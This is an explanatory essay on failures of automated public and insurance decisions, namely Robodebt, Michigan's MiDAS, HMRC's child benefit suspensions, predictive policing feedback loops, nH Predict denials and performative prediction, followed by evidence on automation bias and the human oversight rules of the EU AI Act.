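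On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone. It settled Amato's case shortly afterwards and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. This correction came five years after the first legal advice and two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling.

### Refunds, blame and new law

In 2020 the government promised to refund every debt that was based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in unpaid debts. Ministers had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

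These totals do not give an error rate. Some people who received refunds had probably been overpaid, but without payslips nobody could determine how many or by how much. The Royal Commission also doubted that many of the real debts were large enough to justify the cost of recovering them.

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

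The Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions on 11 March 2026. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced the finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

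Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the anti-corruption commission decided against referring either of the two people it found corrupt for criminal charges. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission cleared Morrison and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The commission examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so its findings do not exonerate those who ignored the tribunal.

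Structural secrecy still explains part of what happened, because two departments shared responsibility and the first-level rulings were unpublished. But the findings against Withnell and Wilson show that individuals also misled the people trying to check. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, by contrast, managers mostly followed the rules.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that staff feedback and important tribunal rulings be brought to senior officials, and that first-level rulings with wider implications be published. It also asked the government to consider a consistent law on automated decisions, which would require agencies to tell people when they use automation, offer a clear route to a review, and open their rules to expert scrutiny. A separate body would audit the systems. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission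 into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

By November 2026 Australia still had no such law. The Attorney-General's department had finished its public consultation in January 2025 but had given no date for a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, had introduced her own bill in September, and the House of Representatives was still considering it.

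Tin Tức also describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, about software that decides how much home care older people receive. The software often underestimates what they need. Assessors still visit them and see the evidence, but the government no longer lets the assessors change the result.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had declared with what employers had reported. When the figures disagreed, it could classify the case as fraud and impose a penalty without a staff member looking at it. The agency reportedly cut about a third of its workforce around the same time, which left fewer people to notice mistakes or answer the phone.

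Northern Express (2025) describes how Martin, an honest claimant, came to face such an accusation. Her part-time job paid her every two weeks, but she had to declare her income weekly, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she had earned US$200 in one week and US$100 in the next, she would have declared US$150 for both, and neither week would have matched. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. In Australia, it was the government that averaged people's earnings and then accused them of hiding money. Martin took a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

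A mismatch like this cannot show fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. To establish intent, the agency sent people a questionnaire. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, says it treated them as "guilty until proven innocent" and asked questions that could lead them to incriminate themselves. People who did not answer in time could receive a fraud finding by default. Michigan's penalties were the highest in the country, at up to four times the sum in dispute.

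Many of the accused did not find out in time to appeal. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give them proper notice in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An earlier review by the auditor had found that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed. That figure alone does not measure how often MiDAS was wrong, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case.

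The state's own review was much more informative because it covered people who had never appealed. The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and in 2016 its staff reviewed the cases that the computer had decided alone. Of 22,427 such cases, 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. This is the source of the widely quoted 93 percent error rate.

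The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also played some part in, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The false-accusation rate for this group is often quoted as 44 percent, and the Michigan League for Public Policy puts it at nearly half.

The final totals do not fit either figure well. In August 2017 the agency announced that it had reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85 percent of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). If these include the machine-only cases, the agency must have reversed about 80 percent of the rest. The final review included more cases than the agency had first described, and the agency may have counted reversals differently.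 The 93 percent rate has a clear source, but the 44 percent rate is uncertain and may be too low.

### Did human involvement help?

The error rate was 93 percent without human involvement and 44 percent with it, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the staff may not have caused the difference. The agency may have sent them the cases with the strongest evidence. If 56 percent of the accusations that reached staff were genuine, and only 7 percent of the others were, staff who approved every accusation without reading it would have produced the same two rates.

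It is also possible that staff prevented many false accusations. If both groups started with seven genuine cases in every hundred, staff would have had to dismiss about 87 of every hundred cases they saw to reduce the share of false accusations to 44 percent. The review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it cannot show how many accusations staff dismissed. The agency also did not define "some level of staff involvement", which could mean a telephone call to the employer or a single click. A fair test would randomly assign flagged cases to the computer alone or to a trained officer, then have reviewers judge all of them by the same standard without knowing who had decided each one.

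Even if the explanation most favourable to the staff is right, the process was still unacceptable with them involved. At a 44 percent error rate, about 12,000 of the 28,000 people they helped to accuse of fraud would have been innocent. An officer who sees only the figures that triggered the accusation has little reason to doubt it. In Martin's case, an officer could have found the mistake by asking how she had calculated her weekly pay.

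Michigan later required staff to review every fraud accusation. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he was still getting calls every day about problems like those of earlier years (*Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits*, 2021). In November 2022 the agency announced that it had chosen a contractor to replace MiDAS. In its response to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that it could not change its existing systems quickly.

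### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the United Kingdom. Some move abroad and keep collecting it. In a 2024 HMRC pilot, the Home Office, the interior ministry, compared a sample of 200,000 claimants with airline passenger records and picked out people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

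*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains why these records could mislead. They included people who had booked or checked in but never flown, and they covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry seemed not to have returned. One family who did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate appeared to have emigrated, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

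HMRC knew about these limits. In the pilot, experienced officers first searched HMRC's payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that claimants were still working in Britain, and ruled out 527 of the 4,183 people. HMRC then suspended the benefit of the other 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived.

At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move this initial search to the end of each enquiry in the national scheme. The experienced officers were not yet available, and HMRC judged the search too complicated for the temporary workers who would replace them. A minister later told the UK Parliament (2025) that HMRC had left out the initial search to "streamline the process". No senior official was responsible for approving the change, and nobody formally assessed its risks.

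HMRC discovered only after the launch that the Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of one. HMRC had separately decided to send an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to most European countries.

Between August and October 2025 HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had accepted that 14,156 of them, or 59 percent, were eligible, and had found 38 percent ineligible. The remaining cases were still open. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reported an earlier count that put the eligible share at 63 percent.

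The true error rate could be higher or lower than 59 percent. HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. But once the problems became public, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have accepted some who had left the UK.

Dropping the payroll search explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC ran a simpler version of the search that autumn, it cleared 5,327 people, more than a third of those wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments. Even in the pilot, which included the search, 39 percent of the people HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because only about half of the claimants in its other child benefit checks were ineligible.

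HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated these decisions, because staff suspended each payment and judged the evidence afterwards. But with the payroll search gone, staff had little evidence to weigh against the travel record when they suspended a payment, so their involvement protected claimants no better than human decisions had in Michigan.

### Why HMRC noticed sooner

| | Check removed | Began on a large scale | Stopped | Duration |
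|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officer's enquiries to recipient and employer | September 2016 | November 2019 | 38 months |
| MiDAS | Staff review before a fraud finding | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months |
| Child benefit | Search of payroll records before suspension | August 2025 | End of October 2025 | Under 3 months |

HMRC found its error much faster than the agencies in Australia and Michigan. Parents noticed at once when a regular payment stopped, whereas many Robodebt notices went to people who had left the benefits system years before. HMRC also counted the calls it answered about the scheme, which rose from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 2,156 four weeks later. Journalists and members of parliament raised the same concerns in October, and no court had to force a change.

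HMRC recognised around the middle of October that it had to act, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month, restored the payroll search and apologised. By the end of December it had completed 93 percent of the cases in which the claimant was eligible. It had no data on how long families had waited on average for their money.

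HMRC corrected the dropped payroll search in less than three months. It took longer to end the practice of stopping payments before asking questions. By the end of the pilot in December 2024, almost two in five suspended families had proved to be eligible, but HMRC kept the practice for another ten months despite this evidence against it.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Its officers now search payroll records first, and the travel data include ferries and trains. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC stops their payments and another month before it ends the benefit. Claimants who do not reply can still lose the benefit, although at first HMRC also tried to reach people by telephone and text message.

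## Predictive policing and insurance denials: feedback that the system itself selects

HMRC found out about its wrongful suspensions because thousands of parents telephoned. By contrast, a drug deal that no officer sees usually goes unreported, so a police force that uses its own records to decide where to patrol learns mostly about the places it already watches. This is selective feedback, in which an organisation sees evidence of error only where its system directed it to look or where someone appealed. American health insurers have a similar problem, because they usually learn that a refusal was wrong only if the patient challenges it.

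Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that commanders can send patrols there. PredPol, the best-known American program, uses a method adapted from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded incident raises the forecast for its area, and the effect fades with time. Suppose such a program sends 60 percent of patrols to one of two districts that have equal amounts of crime. At the end of the year, 60 percent of the crimes that officers discovered would be in that district, because they spent 60 percent of their time there, and the forecast would wrongly appear accurate.

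### Drawing patrols from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a police force sends one officer to one of two areas each day. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every recorded crime in area B. Each morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. It adds another ball of that colour only if she finds a crime. Whatever she finds, the force learns nothing that day about the other area.

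The model assumes that the officer finds crime at the true rate wherever she goes, which favours the software. The aim is to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, and the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on any visit to either area. The chance that the next new ball is red is

(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.6.

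The expected share of red therefore stays at 60 percent however many balls are added. The actual share wanders before settling at a random level, and it has no tendency to return to 50/50. In the model, there is about one chance in four that area A, which started ahead, ends up with less than half of the patrols. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, that chance falls to about 2 percent, because each new record changes the share less. In both cases the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck, not on how much crime each area has. If the officer tossed a coin each morning instead, her records would gradually show that the areas were the same.

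Suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B, and the urn starts evenly split. Area B should receive 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 percent, and the first new ball is black with that probability. But once 52.4 percent of the balls are black, the officer also visits B more often, and the chance that the next new ball is black rises to 54.8 percent. This chance is always higher than the current share of black balls, so B's lead keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 percent.

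If each area starts with 50 records and the urn follows its average path, B's share would take about 300,000 years of daily patrols to reach even 75 percent. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, it would take about eight years. Software that discards old records shifts patrols faster, because early records stop slowing the change. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending nearly all patrols to the busier area, which had only 57 percent of the crime.

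Logging residents' reports as well as officers' discoveries weakens the feedback, because an area without patrols still adds records. If the police give both sources the same weight, B's share in the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent settles at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. For the two Oakland areas, the same formula gives the busier one 60 percent, while the correct figure is 57. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Burglary victims often call the police, while people who buy drugs do not, so the feedback should be strongest for offences that officers discover themselves.

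### Allowing for where the police looked

The remedy is to give less weight to discoveries from heavily patrolled areas. In the urn, someone draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose an officer patrols area A on 90 percent of days and area B on the other 10 percent, with a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on any day in either area. Over 1,000 days she discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps one in ten records from A and nine in ten from B, which leaves about nine from each area.

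An analyst can keep all the records and get the same result by dividing each area's count by its share of patrols. This gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method when a sample covers some groups more heavily than others.

Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on a published version of PredPol's algorithm, filtering the records it received without changing its code. The forecasts stayed around the correct split, though they were still very noisy, whereas without the filter they varied wildly between simulated years and did not settle there.

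The correction needs at least a few patrols in every area, because an area with none produces no discoveries to weight more heavily. It also doesn't adjust for officers searching harder in one place. If officers in area A stop twice as many people per visit, they will record more offences there, and the corrected figures will include that difference as if it were a difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail where records do not reflect actual crime.

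### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data in the urn model came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* describes how, in 2016, they ran PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland police's drug-crime reports for 2010 to predict where drug crime would occur in 2011. For comparison, they used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that police had recorded 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere.

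The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac added the extra crimes those patrols would have discovered, the algorithm's predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

No police force acted on these predictions, and PredPol did not issue them. Some readers also objected that the company trained its software on crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police's crime reports. Two other limits seem more important. Open drug dealing may be more concentrated than drug use, and police could have good reason to focus on it. The feedback loop should also be strongest for offences like drug crime, so the result may not apply to burglary.

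The best field evidence concerns burglary and car crime. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes tests of a PredPol-type forecasting algorithm with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In three Los Angeles divisions, officers received each day's patrol map from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. The algorithm's maps predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, reports that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4 percent for every 1,000 minutes of patrol, compared with patrols using the analysts' maps. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded the company behind PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison stronger than most evidence on the subject.

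*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham and colleagues, 2018) used arrest records from the Los Angeles experiments to compare days when the algorithm directed patrols with days when analysts did. It found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. It does not show that either was unbiased, since the analysts also worked from police records. The trial also could not reveal a runaway loop, because discoveries from both kinds of day went into the same database. Researchers would have to let the software direct patrols in one set of districts for years and compare them with similar districts to observe such a loop.

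Independent evidence of accuracy is scarce. The Markup (2021) examined which neighbourhoods PredPol had targeted and noted that companies had not released the raw data needed for most independent reviews. In 2023 it compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police, and fewer than 100 matched. That is a poor record, though a forecast for a small area over a few hours will usually miss even if it beats guessing. A fairer test would compare the software's predictions with those of a human analyst choosing the same number of areas, as the Los Angeles trial did.

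Ensign and colleagues have proved that if police send patrols based only on the crime officers discover, the patrols will concentrate in one area, even if the officers are honest. Nobody appears to have measured how far this has happened in a real police force. In the Los Angeles trial, many of the records would have come from victims, who can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby.

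### Denials that nobody appeals

Insurers receive evidence of wrong denials mainly from the people they turn down. About 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of the public Medicare programme. Nearly all need their insurer's approval before some expensive treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) contains the latest national figures. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions they reconsidered.

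It is tempting to conclude that about 80 percent of all denials are wrong. But the figures cover only the denials that someone appealed. Let u be the share of the other denials that insurers would also have reversed on appeal. The share for all denials is then

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u.

| Share of unappealed denials that insurers would have reversed (u) | Share of all denials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
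| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 98% |

The published data are consistent with every row. Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would make u lower than 80.7 percent. But some patients do not appeal because they are too ill or do not know they can, and their cases may be just as strong.

There are some hints that u is not close to zero. The share of denials that patients appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials every year. If only the strongest cases had reached appeal at first, the reversal rate should have fallen as more patients appealed. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6 percent of their denials and won 51 percent of those appeals, both the lowest shares of any large insurer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fewer appeals meant stronger ones, although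 Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The insurers also decide these appeals themselves, so some of the denials they upheld may have been wrong. Appeals cannot reveal approvals that an insurer should have refused, because patients do not appeal approvals. So even if every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, it would not follow that nearly all of an insurer's mistakes are wrongful denials.

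Michigan's unemployment agency settled a similar question by reviewing fraud accusations that nobody had appealed. An insurer could do the same with a random sample of denials. Medicare does not yet collect national figures on them by type of service, but a pilot began in 2026 and officials expect to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about automated denials concerns nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an account by a critic of the industry, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for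 about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18. The other 9,980 could include thousands of errors or hardly any, so the "90 percent error rate" that news reports and social media posts often give the tool describes only the denials that patients appealed. Federal investigators reportedly found an even higher reversal rate, 97 percent, for appeals against denials that naviHealth had processed, but that figure also leaves out denials nobody appealed.

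UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). However, the news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If so, employees would have had little freedom to disagree with the tool, whoever formally made the decision.

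The case began in November 2023. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The central question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise it made to members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims.

UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The company must also hand over performance reviews for the staff who recommend how long care should last, but it may withhold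 the tool's source code, rules and data. The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but the increase alone does not show that the extra denials were wrong or that the tool caused them.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the "filed-rate doctrine", which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request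 came more than a year too late.

Humana also used nH Predict and faces a similar suit. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients suing Cigna over a different automated system asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of three million people.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

The reported 1 percent target would also make nH Predict look more accurate than it was. If staff end each patient's care on the day the tool projects, the recorded stays will match the projections whether or not patients were ready to go home. Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back almost a century to work on economic forecasting. The urn model describes a different problem, because its patrols change what the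 police record but not how much crime there is.

Retraining on the results can then make things worse. In an invented example, half of an insurer's patients need 10 days of care and half need 30. The insurer's program cannot tell the two groups apart, so it starts by forecasting the correct average, 20 days, for everyone. The insurer pays for no care beyond the forecast, and no patient appeals or pays for more care herself. Each year engineers reset the forecast to the average recorded stay.

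| Year | Forecast | Stay of patients who need 10 days | Stay of patients who need 30 days | Average recorded stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the end the forecast matches every patient's recorded stay, so an auditor who compared the two would find no error, even though half of the patients lose 20 days of care that they need. There is no public evidence that naviHealth retrained nH Predict in this way.

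Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(θ) be the data that appear once an organisation uses a model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on a case z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its own use produces. Engineers who retrain it on those data will get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk, when each model's risk is measured on the data that its own use produces. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the optimal model's risk is never higher than the stable model's. The two models are generally different.

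In the invented example, the 10-day forecast is both stable and optimal because its error is zero, but neither property rules out harm to patients. The error function ℓ measures only the gap between the forecast and the recorded stay, so sending a patient home too early does not increase it. Someone would have to add that harm to ℓ, for instance by including patients who return to hospital.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out that repeated retraining settles on a stable model when, roughly, the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. A survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a similar result for generative models that learn from their own output, where retraining converges if the share of generated material in the new data is small enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026)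 extends such guarantees to a much wider range of problems. These results are useful to engineers who want a system that stops changing, but the system may still be wrong when it does.

Retraining hides an error when the forecast determines which cases engineers see or the outcomes they later treat as the truth. In the insurance example, the long stays that would have corrected the forecast never happen. If half of the patients who need 30 days could stay that long, the forecast would settle at about 16.7 days instead of 10, and the records would still contain many stays far longer than predicted. If all of them could, the forecast would remain at the correct 20 days.

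Patrols can also deter burglars, in which case the police will record fewer burglaries than the software predicted. If engineers then retrain the software on those records, it may send the patrols elsewhere even though they were preventing burglaries.

Retraining can correct an error when the forecast has no effect on the outcome and engineers see the outcome in every case. Weather services can learn from their mistakes because a forecast of rain does not change whether it rains, and rain gauges record the result either way. A police force can come closer to these conditions by adjusting the number of crimes officers discover for the time they spend on patrol, and by relying on crimes that victims report. An insurer could ask doctors, before they see the forecast, how many days of care a patient needs, and train the program on their answers.

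## The duty to keep a human in charge, tested by experiments

UnitedHealth promised its members that clinical staff and physicians would decide their claims. Human oversight of many AI systems will soon be a legal duty under Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The article relies on a person to notice when a machine is wrong. By then, psychologists had spent more than thirty years testing whether people can do this.

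### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to sort job applicants, assess borrowers and decide who receives public benefits. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. They must design each system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that she be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

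When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, two competent people must also separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border control, migration and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

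These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Horizon or Robodebt.

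The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but design and working conditions also cause it. A provider can put a warning in the manual but has little control over how many cases an agency gives each officer per hour.

### Pilots, radiologists and planted errors

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. Some pilots used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of these pilots, 75 percent followed the advice. Among pilots with a traditional paper checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine, so the automated advice tripled the error rate.

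Following bad advice is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that announced important events. When the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, its users noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer.

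Professionals make the error of following wrong automated advice in their own field. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

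A wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, and a product that erred in 30 percent of cases would not stay on the market for long. Experience helped these radiologists, but it does not reliably prevent mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

Trials with language models have found the same weakness. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received only correct advice, and the adjusted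 difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. Neither group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right did not remove the effect. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results depend little on how often a particular model is wrong, even though better models have appeared since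 these trials.

### Does a warning help?

The Pakistani doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had more than the awareness that Article 14 requires, but errors in the advice still misled them.

An older study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at spotting what the machine had missed. Two people working together made as many errors of both kinds as one person alone. This result is a reason for caution about the AI Act's rule for biometric matches, but it does not refute the rule, because the Act requires the two people to check separately. Two officers who judge a photograph without seeing each other's answers may do better than a pair who discuss it.

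Article 14 also mentions tools for interpreting a system's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Simply teaching overseers to distrust the machine is also dangerous. On the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, the captain had learned that a new navigation system was prone to faults, so he used it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off several safeguards. In August 2017 the crew lost track of which station was steering, and ten sailors died in a collision.

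### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced accuracy by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

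To see how this can happen, suppose an officer reviews 1,000 decisions and overturns 75 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones.

| | Poor program | Good program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions that she corrects | 150 | 30 |
| Right decisions that she overturns | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 90 | 58 |

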